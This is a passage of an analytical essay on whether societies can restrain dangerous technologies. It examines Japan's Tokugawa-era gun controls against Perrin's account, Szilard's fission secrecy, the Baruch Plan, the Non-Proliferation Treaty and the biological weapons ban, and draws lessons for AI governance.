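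It is too soon to call this a failure. Three months after the report of the ozone hole, governments had not agreed to any cuts either. But they had time for two more years of negotiation, whereas the 6 to 12 months Amodei estimated would end between March and September 2027. If an AI treaty took as long to enter into force after the July break-in as the Protocol did after the report of the hole, it would take effect in February 2030.

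### A warning with a remedy ready

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced a discovery that people were much better equipped to respond to. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the *cryptography* that protects the internet, meaning the mathematical methods that keep messages secret and prove who sent them. The weaknesses had always existed, but nobody had publicly reported them. The companies described no immediate threat to the public and did not name the affected methods.

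People had time to respond partly because the companies were looking for such weaknesses before release. If they had released the models first, customers might have found the weaknesses at the same time as the people who had to repair them. Instead the companies told the American government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. In this case secrecy lengthens the warning time, W, because W ends when an attacker can exploit the weaknesses.

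The other reason is that a remedy already existed. Cryptographers have long known that a large quantum computer, a machine that uses the physics of very small particles to calculate, could break much of today's cryptography. In 2016 NIST, the American standards agency, asked for replacements that such a computer could not break, and it published the first standards in 2024. These rest on different mathematics, so the new weaknesses do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch to them several years from now, but will switch in the first half of 2027 instead. If NIST had not prepared for quantum computers, the eight years of work on replacements would have started only in 2026.

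The American government also responded before any known harm. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), publicly acknowledged the discoveries, and the NSA called for an immediate move to the new standards. But the official messages were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the joint notice described no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice described a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both could be true if the danger is serious but not yet close. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, takes the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse is imminent. Outsiders can't check this without knowing which methods are weak.

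There may still be too little time. If two companies found the weaknesses separately, a third could find them too, and the companies point out that other countries also have laboratories. Perrigo reported in July that freely downloadable models were widely thought to be three to six months behind the leading closed ones. The models that found the weaknesses were unreleased, so others may need longer than that to catch up, but Anthropic and OpenAI will need up to seven months to convert their own systems. Banks, hospitals and governments with older equipment will probably take longer.

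This event is the hardest of 2026 to reconcile with the fire alarm argument. Officials and companies acted on an AI discovery that had harmed nobody and that the public could not inspect. They could do so for much the same reason that governments could ban CFC spray cans in 1978. A substitute was available and nobody had to give up the product, whereas a more capable AI model has no such substitute.

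## Whether Japan gave up the gun

Governments could phase out CFCs because refrigerators worked just as well without them. Giving up a weapon is harder, since a country that keeps it may use it against one that doesn't. Japan is the best-known claimed example of a country giving one up. It adopted firearms in the sixteenth century and, in the popular account, went back to the sword in the seventeenth.

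The account comes from *Giving Up the Gun*, a short 1979 book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. According to Chinese Martial Studies' *Forgetting About the Gun* (2020), Perrin's real interest was nuclear disarmament, and he hoped Japan's example would show that a country can give up an advanced weapon.

### Perrin's story

In 1543 a storm drove a ship carrying Portuguese traders to the Japanese island of Tanegashima. The traders had matchlock muskets, guns that fire when a burning cord touches the powder. The island's lord bought two and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a page from Japan's ministry responsible for tourism. Japan was in the middle of a long civil war, so the copies spread quickly. *A Giant Step Back*, Watt's (1979) review of Perrin's book, repeats Perrin's figures that one army could bring 10,000 gunners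 to a battle by 1575 and that the Japanese could land 40,000 in Korea twenty years later. Perrin believed Japan had by then probably overtaken every European country in the number and quality of its guns, though not in artillery.

The Tokugawa family won the wars and ruled from 1603 to 1868 as shoguns, or military rulers. In Perrin's account, they reduced the supply of guns without ever banning them. The blogger lupusyonderboy explains how in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*. In 1607 the government ordered gunsmiths to move to one town, Nagahama, and to get government approval for every sale. It approved almost no orders except its own, and paid the gunsmiths even when they made nothing. By 1673 it was ordering 53 large matchlocks one year and 334 small ones the next. For most of the eighteenth century the figures were 35 and 250. At that rate, it would have taken 70 years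 to equip the 10,000 gunners of 1575.

Perrin's main explanation is that the samurai, the warrior class, hated guns. They had spent their lives mastering the sword, and a quickly trained peasant could now shoot them dead. They also thought swordsmanship beautiful and shooting ungraceful. An essay hosted by the Nippon Foundation attributes three further reasons to him: the Japanese wanted to restore a code of ethics that guns had undermined, they despised a Western culture they associated with guns, Christianity and commerce, and foreigners already thought Japan too strong to invade. If the last reason is right, Japan could let its weapons fall behind with little risk of invasion.

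Perrin wanted to refute the idea that people will inevitably use any technology they develop. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 1)*, by lupusyonderboy, quotes him as writing that Japan "voluntarily chose to give up an advanced military weapon" and succeeded. He concluded that people can control technology, and that a country can be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. Watt, a historian, accepted neither conclusion. He doubted that a feudal country, closed to foreigners and at peace for generations, could prove anything so general. Historians of Japan also question Perrin's facts, which Watt did not.

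### What the sword hunt took

*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) brings together work by Japanese historians, including Hisashi Fujiki, Kouichi Takei and Manabu Tsukamoto, who reject Perrin's argument because it does not fit the surviving records. Most of their work is in Japanese, which helps explain why English-speaking writers kept repeating Perrin's argument for decades.

Many versions of the story begin in 1588, when Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled Japan before the Tokugawa, ordered a "sword hunt". The first article of his order required villagers to hand over their swords, short swords, bows, spears and firearms. The second article mentioned only swords and short swords, and in practice officials mostly wanted these. A document from Kaga province lists 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns. Other orders allowed villagers to keep guns for shooting the boar, deer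 and monkeys that ate their crops. In three areas near Hideyoshi's castle, villagers could own guns but not fire them.

Fujiki and Takei conclude that the main purpose was to make rank visible. Warriors could wear a long and a short sword, and other people were supposed to leave fighting to them. Even this rule varied from place to place. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto, in southern Japan, ordered ordinary villagers to carry short swords and penalised those who didn't.

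### Counting the guns

Local surveys show how many guns remained. The figures in this table come from Enomoto:

| Place | Year | Guns among villagers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major parts of Kumamoto | 1634 | 1,630 | |
| Major parts of Kumamoto | 1641 | 2,173 | |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | More than 1,000 | 200 among the domain's warriors |
| Shiiba mountain | 1745 | 436 | 955 households |
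| Shiiba mountain | 1836 | 586 | |

Kirkus Reviews (1979), summarising Perrin, dates the turn away from guns to the years after 1637. Yet the number of guns counted in Kumamoto rose by a third between 1634 and 1641. More than a century later, the villages of Shiiba still had almost one gun for every two households. These were hunting villages, so we can't assume the rest of the country had as many. But the figures from Matsumoto are hard to reconcile with the idea that the warrior class had taken guns away from peasants.

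The Amakusa uprising of 1637 and its aftermath count against Perrin. An estimated 14,000 villagers rebelled against their lords, and it took a force of about 120,000 to defeat them. One of the lords then confiscated 324 guns from the few surviving rebels in his territory. The central government dismissed him for failing to prevent the revolt, and in 1639 his successor gave the guns back. It's hard to imagine a new lord doing this if the government that had just appointed him wanted to rid the country of firearms.

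Gun-making also collapsed later than Perrin's account suggests. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made about 290 guns a year in the 1620s and about 2,500 a year in the 1660s. Their output then fell to at most 500 a year by around 1700. Perrin's figures for Nagahama show how few guns the shogunate ordered there, but not how many guns people owned or how many other gunsmiths made. Some lords also evaded the restrictions. According to MLIT, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to learn gun-making and set up a works that operated until the nineteenth century.

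### What the government did control

Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for much of the period people regarded village guns as farm tools, used to scare or kill animals, not to fight one another. In the 1840s, fear of armed gangs led villagers to treat guns as weapons again.

Villagers needed permission to have a gun. Each gun nominally belonged to the lord, whose officials kept a register, but the village decided who could use it. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep his gun for another year. The village judged him selfish and gave it to someone it trusted more. Villagers also sealed guns that nobody was using and reported repairs so that officials could update the register.

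Officials did take unlicensed guns away. One survey in the domain of Kishū recorded about 7,000 guns for hunting or scaring animals and about 8,000 confiscated guns. Many owners lost their guns, although Enomoto's conclusion that guns "were never given up" is right about the country as a whole.

The limits on how people used guns are more impressive. In 1610 the shogunate threatened to kill everyone in any village that used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. What historians describe as an informal agreement also helped keep the peace. Villagers sometimes brought guns when they protested against their lords, but they fired them as signals and not at people. Lords generally didn't shoot at protesters either, partly because a lord who did so might lose his legitimacy in the eyes of the people he governed. The agreement mostly held for some two centuries, even though guns were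 within reach. It probably helped that anyone could tell the difference between shooting an animal and shooting a person.

Warriors kept their guns too. According to Chinese Martial Studies, the shogunate reminded lords that the law required them to store large numbers of muskets and train their men to use them. Lauro (2012), in *Displaying Authority*, describes guns in processions, weddings and funerals, and schools that taught shooting as a martial art. Lauro rejects the idea of a "reversion to the sword" but agrees that gun production and technology declined. Japanese rulers knew about the flintlock, which fires with a spark instead of a burning cord, but never adopted it widely.

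### Choice or lack of need

Historians disagree about why Japanese guns stopped improving. In a review that lupusyonderboy quotes, Conrad Totman writes, "Guns went out of style because war ended." Alexander Astroth argues instead that the shogunate ended production and innovation to keep guns from the lords.

China's guns also stagnated in peacetime. According to Chinese Martial Studies, they were probably the most advanced in the world when the Ming dynasty began in the fourteenth century. After a few decades of peace, the government stopped investing in them, and interest revived only when the dynasty began to collapse. The same thing happened under the next dynasty, the Qing, whose government knew about flintlocks but didn't pay for them. In the mid-nineteenth century a civil war killed some 20 million people, and by its end privately funded militias had the latest European muskets. China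 had no samurai who objected to guns, so Perrin's main explanation does not apply there. Peace may therefore be enough to explain the slow development in Japan.

The lord of Sendai had to make guns in secret, which peace does not explain. He evidently wanted more than the shogunate would allow, so its restrictions held back at least some demand. The peace also depended partly on control of the lords by the shogunate, which limited their fortifications and held their relatives hostage. The lack of need for guns and the deliberate restrictions on them therefore supported each other. But the shogunate kept its own guns, so this was a victor preventing its former rivals from rearming rather than a society renouncing a weapon.

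In Perrin's defence, lupusyonderboy says it would be perfectly welcome if the world got rid of its nuclear weapons because they had gone out of style. That's fair, since a weapon does little harm while nobody wants it. But the argument doesn't apply to a technology that people do want. Japanese villagers kept their guns throughout the peace because guns were useful for something besides war, and AI also has uses besides war.

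### When outsiders arrived

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American warships to open Japan to foreign trade. According to lecture slides by the University of Tokyo historian Hoya, the shogunate planned in 1855 to manufacture 10,000 guns, and gunnery teachers working under contract had made 8,000 by 1861. Firearms seem to have been less familiar on Tanegashima, where the first muskets had landed. Another American naval officer visited the island in 1855 and reported that its people seemed "scarcely to know the use of firearms".

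Most of these guns were copies of a Dutch musket from 1845, and better guns were already arriving from the United States. These were rifles, which have grooves in the barrel that make the bullet spin and fly straighter. In a test that Hoya cites, shooters hit a large target 300 yards away with 16% of their shots using muskets of the older type and 55% using one of the new rifles. In 1865 the lord of Satsuma, in the far south, watched a contest between Japanese and Western guns. Matchlock experts mostly missed a metal target at 200 yards, and their few hits left faint white marks. An eleven-year-old boy with an American rifle sent bullets halfway through the metal.

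Satsuma bought thousands of foreign guns over the next few years. The shogunate had tried to limit the lords' weapons for more than two centuries, but it was short of money and now had to encourage them to rearm themselves. In the war of 1868–69, Satsuma and its allies defeated the shogunate's remaining forces.

The shogunate could restrain gun-making for so long because it had authority over nearly everyone who might have defied it, and no foreign army threatened Japan. Within its own borders it came close to being what Bostrom calls a singleton. Once stronger outsiders arrived, it took only two years to plan large-scale gun production. This fits the argument that competition eventually harms those who refuse a useful technology, though in Japan that took more than two hundred years. It also suggests how quickly a country can resume work on a neglected technology. Japan still had gunsmiths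 and gunnery teachers, and it could buy from abroad what it could not yet make.

### The story's later uses

People have kept repeating Perrin's version despite the criticism. Questions for a course on technology, published by MIT OpenCourseWare in 2003, treated the story as fact and asked what people could learn from it "to save ourselves from destruction and dehumanization". American supporters of gun control cite Japan as proof that strict gun laws can take root in a culture, while the gun-rights advocate David Kopel argues that it proves such laws need a dictatorship.

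Enomoto traces Japan's present gun laws to the occupation after the Second World War, when the Allied forces ordered the Japanese government to disarm civilians. By the end of March 1946, the government had collected 384,212 hunting rifles and nearly 900,000 swords, along with large numbers of military weapons. This disarmament, though imposed from outside, came closer to giving up the gun than anything the shoguns did.

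lupusyonderboy, who worries about countries handing their arsenals to AI systems, offers Japan as the only known case of people un-inventing something. He mentions the historians' objections and admits that a central government did the disarming, so the method would not work between countries without a world state. He still thinks there is "a world of difference" between having no precedent and having an imperfect one. But the surviving counts show that Japan isn't a precedent for un-inventing anything. Maas's description of it as a delay is easier to defend, if it means a delay in adopting better guns and not guns in general. For AI, the closest equivalent would be continuing to use existing systems under licence while holding back more capable ones. The shogunate managed something like that with firearms, but it had no foreign rival to watch until 1853.

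## Nuclear and biological weapons: restraint between rival states

The shoguns could neglect their guns because nobody abroad threatened them. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each faced a rival that might use whatever weapon the other gave up, so their record is a test of whether rivals always race. They built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but they also helped keep most other countries from building any. The United States ended its biological weapons program, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own.

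### Szilard's secret

Leo Szilard tried to stop dangerous knowledge from spreading before anyone knew whether a nuclear weapon was possible. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his attempt from letters and interviews. In the mid-1930s Szilard patented his idea for a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". British physicists suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the methods he was considering at the time.

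In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that scientists had split the uranium atom. If each split released neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible. When Szilard suggested keeping such work secret, Enrico Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group. In his recollections, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he wanted physicists in England, France and America to discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if neutrons appeared. But he also told Joliot to expect a telegram if anyone agreed on a plan, and it came eight weeks later, after the French had published their discovery that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

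The plan still came close to working. Fermi disliked it but agreed to delay his own group's papers when colleagues outvoted him. Leading British physicists and a Washington laboratory doing similar work promised their support. Only the French refused. Joliot answered in early April that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, and that he would publish.

Joliot's group believed in open science, but they also had practical reasons to publish. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew was the idea of two refugees with no authority. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard's letter and had not mentioned secrecy. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed for research on nuclear power. A mistaken American press release had also convinced them that the important facts were already public.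 They raced to publish because they wanted credit and funding and didn't trust their rivals to wait, though none of them was trying to build a bomb.

A paper published on 22 April estimated that each uranium nucleus releases between three and four neutrons when it splits. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began official research on uranium.

Secrecy took hold in the United States a year later. Szilard withheld his paper on how to build a reactor and pressed others to withhold their work too. The most important result they held back was a measurement by Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, which showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use graphite. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia University, eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists measured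 carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned instead to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before publishing them. Within a few weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (Smyth, 1945), the American government's official account, dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Both describe the scheme as voluntary and successful.

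By the summer of 1940, German troops were overrunning France, and American physicists who would have refused to withhold their fission papers six months earlier felt that they were almost at war. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had already stopped publishing such work, so the Americans no longer feared that a foreign rival would get the credit. Gregory Breit also had a better plan for withholding papers than Szilard's. He acted through the National Research Council rather than as a private individual, as Szilard had. A few editors could stop a paper from any American laboratory, so the plan didn't depend on a promise from each physicist. Breit also expected to publish the papers eventually with their original dates, so their authors would lose less by waiting.

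This secrecy probably slowed the German bomb project, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes research Grace did for the institute, co-founded by Yudkowsky. But it may not have mattered much, because the Germans fell far behind for other reasons. The secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from pursuing a bomb. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped mentioning fission, guessed why, and urged Stalin to start a bomb project. Soviet spies later obtained many of the details.

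Szilard urged the American government to support uranium research while he campaigned for secrecy. He and his colleagues kept knowledge from an enemy, which is much easier to agree on than giving up a weapon oneself.

### The Baruch Plan

After Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, offered to give them up on certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented the plan to a United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. Williams (2005) quotes his opening words: "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead." Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the Baruch Plan as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy.

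Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the plan to a report by a group of experts including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The experts thought inspection alone could not keep countries from misusing their nuclear plants. They proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. It would spread these plants across several countries, so no country would gain a great advantage if the agreement collapsed. Countries could still have their own power stations, using fuel the experts hoped to make useless for weapons. Other scientists doubted at the time that this could be done, and nobody has found a way to do it.

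Baruch reduced what the authority would own and left mining to private companies. He also added swift punishment for any country that broke the rules. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with his own plan.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | A survey of each country's nuclear resources, including the Soviet Union's | A ban on making or using nuclear weapons |
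| American bombs | Given up at the last stage | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishing violations | International punishment that no country could veto | Punishment under each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto still in force |

Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium supplies while American factories were still making bombs, and the United States could then have abandoned the agreement. Under the Soviet plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs with little assurance that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own. When the commission voted in December, ten members supported the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was enough to block it.

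Baruch made agreement harder by insisting on abolishing the veto. Critics pointed out that this would make no practical difference, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without the Security Council's permission. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They call its failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb and didn't want foreign inspectors in his country. Many American officials expected their country's monopoly to last for years and were in no hurry to give it up. One war plan assumed it would last until 1956. Two senior government scientists had been much more accurate in 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

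The most serious obstacle was that inspection itself looked dangerous to the Soviet Union. To be sure the country had no secret bomb programme, inspectors would have had to see much of it, and what they learned could have helped American bombers find their targets. The Soviet fear was reasonable, since several American generals and well-known writers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. In the race game, reliable inspection lets two wary rivals hold back. This works only if each country fears the inspectors less than it fears its rival's weapons.

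Secrecy also caused confusion on the American side. In January 1946, military planners assumed the country had 196 bombs when it had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked the following year to learn how few there were.

The American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. People who say that rivals will race are right about these years. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, and that historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They can imagine international control succeeding only in very different circumstances, such as a less ambitious Soviet Union or two equally strong sides.

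### The countries that never built the bomb

By 1963 Britain and France also had nuclear weapons. In March of that year President Kennedy told reporters that, unless efforts to stop nuclear testing succeeded, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975.

| Year | Kennedy's warning | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | | 4 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons |
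| 1975 | 15–20 | 7, counting India, which had tested a device but called it peaceful |
| 2026 | | 9 |

Kennedy wanted support for a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to describe a bad outcome. Many of the countries that could have built a bomb may never have wanted one. The table therefore does not measure how much treaties achieved, but it does show that a very powerful weapon can spread slowly, since most of the countries able to build the bomb still don't have it eighty-one years after the first test.

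The main treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signing in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire any and agreed to let international inspectors check their nuclear materials. In return, they could have nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. Almost every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced that it was leaving in 2003, three years before its first test.

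The American and Soviet governments could agree on this treaty because they had to give up so little. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other. Both then had an interest in keeping the bomb from anyone else, and they had ways to press other countries to comply. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want their own bombs, and in the 1970s the United States used the threat of withdrawing its support to stop weapons programmes in South Korea and Taiwan.

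Inspection under the treaty has worked imperfectly. Iraq was a member, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that it had also been running a large secret programme. Many governments later agreed to give inspectors wider powers, including access to undeclared sites.

The treaty would be of limited use as a model for AI. An equivalent agreement would let the United States and China keep developing the most powerful systems while everyone else abstained. That might reduce the number of possible developers, which has some value given the unilateralist's curse, but it would not stop the two leaders from racing each other.

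### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had secretly made six bombs by the end of the 1980s and was working on a seventh. During those years it was fighting Cuban- and Soviet-backed forces in Angola, and much of the world shunned it because of apartheid.

F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in 1989 and soon decided to end its nuclear weapons programme. Technicians took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium from their cores. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk told the public about the bombs only in March 1993. International inspectors compared records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained and found nothing to suggest that any was missing.

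South Africa's disarmament was a true renunciation, unlike anything the shoguns did, because the government destroyed every working weapon it had. The decision was also relatively easy. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was in decline, and no rival stood to gain much from South Africa's disarmament. The bombs also stood in the way of better relations with other countries. Some historians think that de Klerk's government also didn't want to leave the bombs to the black-led government that was likely to succeed it.

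Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on their territory, and had sent the last of them to Russia by 1996. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of the weapons, so keeping them might not have protected it. But the invasions give other governments a reason not to disarm in exchange for a promise.

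### Where nuclear limits stand in late 2026

For several decades the United States and Russia agreed to limit their largest weapons. One of these agreements, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, is Anthropic's example of working verification, but the United States left it in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The last agreement, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without such a limit for the first time in decades, according to *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026).

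Russia and the United States reportedly had an informal understanding that neither would do anything drastic for six months. According to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, but the American government wanted a better agreement that included China. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time.

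Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they jointly declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised to discuss nuclear risks, without saying when. They announced no talks on reducing their arsenals. Trump said of nuclear weapons, "It’s not an easy thing to do – give them up." China has always refused three-way reductions because it has far fewer weapons than the other two.

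The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 it had an estimated 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that published the estimate, notes that the total is still falling. But the number available for use rose by about 130 over the year, to 9,745. The United States and Russia dismantled most of their warheads, then let the agreements that had helped them do so lapse.

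### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. The country had been developing these weapons since the Second World War and could spread anthrax and several other diseases. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years without waiting for any other country to do the same.

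Biological weapons were of doubtful military value. Sunlight kills many germs, a change of wind can carry them back towards the attacker, and they take days to make soldiers ill. American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s did suggest that aircraft could spread them across very large areas, but the United States already had nuclear weapons for attacks on that scale. Nixon said privately that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, according to his speechwriter William Safire.

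As Joy noted, the programme could also have armed the country's enemies. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson made a similar case to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and a former Harvard colleague, stressing that such cheap weapons would help poorer countries most. Political pressure also contributed. Many people were angry about the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army nerve gas test site in Utah. By giving up biological weapons, Nixon could answer some of this criticism while his forces kept using tear gas and herbicides.

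The American government therefore thought it was better off without these weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Its choice was more like the American decision to control CFCs than a prisoner's dilemma. Nixon's decision shows that a great power can give up a type of weapon on its own, but not that it would give up one it expected to need.

### The Soviet breach

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members, now more than 180 countries, promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The treaty does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet governments had long objected to foreign inspectors, and American officials saw little reason to insist on inspections for weapons the United States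 had already given up.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. From about 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a network of apparently civilian institutes where scientists used the new methods of genetic engineering to make diseases more dangerous. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

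Ken Alibek, who became one of Biopreparat's leaders, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme better. Without inspections, the United States had no regular way to prove them wrong. Distrust was probably only one reason for the Soviet programme, since ambitious scientists also persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would produce much better weapons.

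In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Officials blamed infected meat. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but for years some scientists, including Meselson, thought the official story plausible. Tissue samples kept by two local doctors showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk after the Soviet Union collapsed. The team identified 66 people who had died and found that on 2 April most of them had been in a narrow strip running south from the military laboratory (Meselson and colleagues, 1994, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*). Farm animals had died of anthrax in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The wind had been blowing in that direction on 2 April, and infected meat would not have produced such a pattern.

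People who had worked in the programme revealed the rest of it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described what Biopreparat did. The American and British governments complained privately to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent experts to visit several sites, where their hosts denied everything. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak and ordered an end to work on biological weapons. Alibek moved to the United States the same year and revealed much more. Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign experts. The American government has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

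Other governments therefore had a strong hint seven years after the signing and a detailed account after 17. The treaty did not stop a government that wanted the weapons and expected to get away with making them. Similar delays are likely under any treaty without inspections.

The breach is much weaker evidence that bans can't work at all. Nobody was checking compliance, so the case doesn't show whether inspectors would have caught or deterred the Soviet Union. Most members appear to have kept their promise, though many probably never wanted the weapons. The United States didn't resume its own programme when it learned of the cheating, and the Soviet Union gained no obvious advantage from 20 years of it. But the United States could withstand being deceived because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country deceived about a rival's superintelligence might have no comparable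 deterrent.

Negotiators spent years on a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the American government rejected it in 2001. It argued that inspectors would learn the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories without catching anyone determined to cheat. Soviet leaders had a stronger objection of the same kind to nuclear inspections in 1946.

### The two kinds of weapon compared

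| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Detectability | Low for a finished bomb, but high for tests and for most of the large plants that make the material | Low, because a weapons plant can look like a vaccine factory and a small sample can grow into a large stock |
| Military value | Very high, though extra warheads add less and less | Doubtful for a country that has nuclear weapons |
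| Number of actors | Nine countries have them, and a few dozen could probably build them | Many countries could make them, and perhaps some small groups |
| Inspection | International inspectors in countries without the bomb, and no treaty inspections now between the United States and Russia | None under the convention |

Governments gave up biological weapons, which were harder to inspect, but kept the nuclear weapons they valued more, even though they could count many of them from space. How much a government wants a weapon therefore seems to matter more than how easily others can check on it. Inspection helped to sustain agreements such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but governments had other reasons for making them.

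This is discouraging for restraint on AI, which promises both military power and large profits. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a uranium plant, but a finished model, like a sample of germs, is easy to copy and conceal.

### How far the nuclear comparison helps with AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. They cover the early years of the bomb, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies are very different.

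People who study AI have borrowed ideas from nuclear strategy. One proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", adapts the idea that two countries won't attack if each can destroy the other. Countries would deter rivals from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage their projects. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that an AI agreement which locks in one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. Another work in the review points out that spies got secrets out of Los Alamos despite wartime security. It argues that a leading AI project should therefore expect rivals to be close behind, and shouldn't leave safety research until the last moment, when there will be little time for it.

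Hatz also argues that ambitious proposals are respectable because serious people once considered putting the world's uranium under international ownership. This is true, but the proposal failed, so the episode is better evidence that governments will discuss such ideas than that they will accept them.

The reviewed works also acknowledge many differences between AI and nuclear weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies do most of the development, and the technology changes faster than international institutions usually can. A developer can also publish a finished AI model for anyone to copy, which has no nuclear equivalent. Governments do not agree about the danger of AI as they did about the bomb after Hiroshima, although that agreement was not enough to save the Baruch Plan. Many of the works discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries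 out nuclear inspections, but most of them stress that the agency's approach fits AI poorly. The works on safety rules within one country are more optimistic, perhaps because a government can enforce its own laws without trusting a rival.

The review probably makes the nuclear comparison look more useful than it is. Hatz included only works that draw lessons for AI from a nuclear case or theory and examine that case or theory closely enough. Scholars who think the comparison is a waste of time would seldom write such works.

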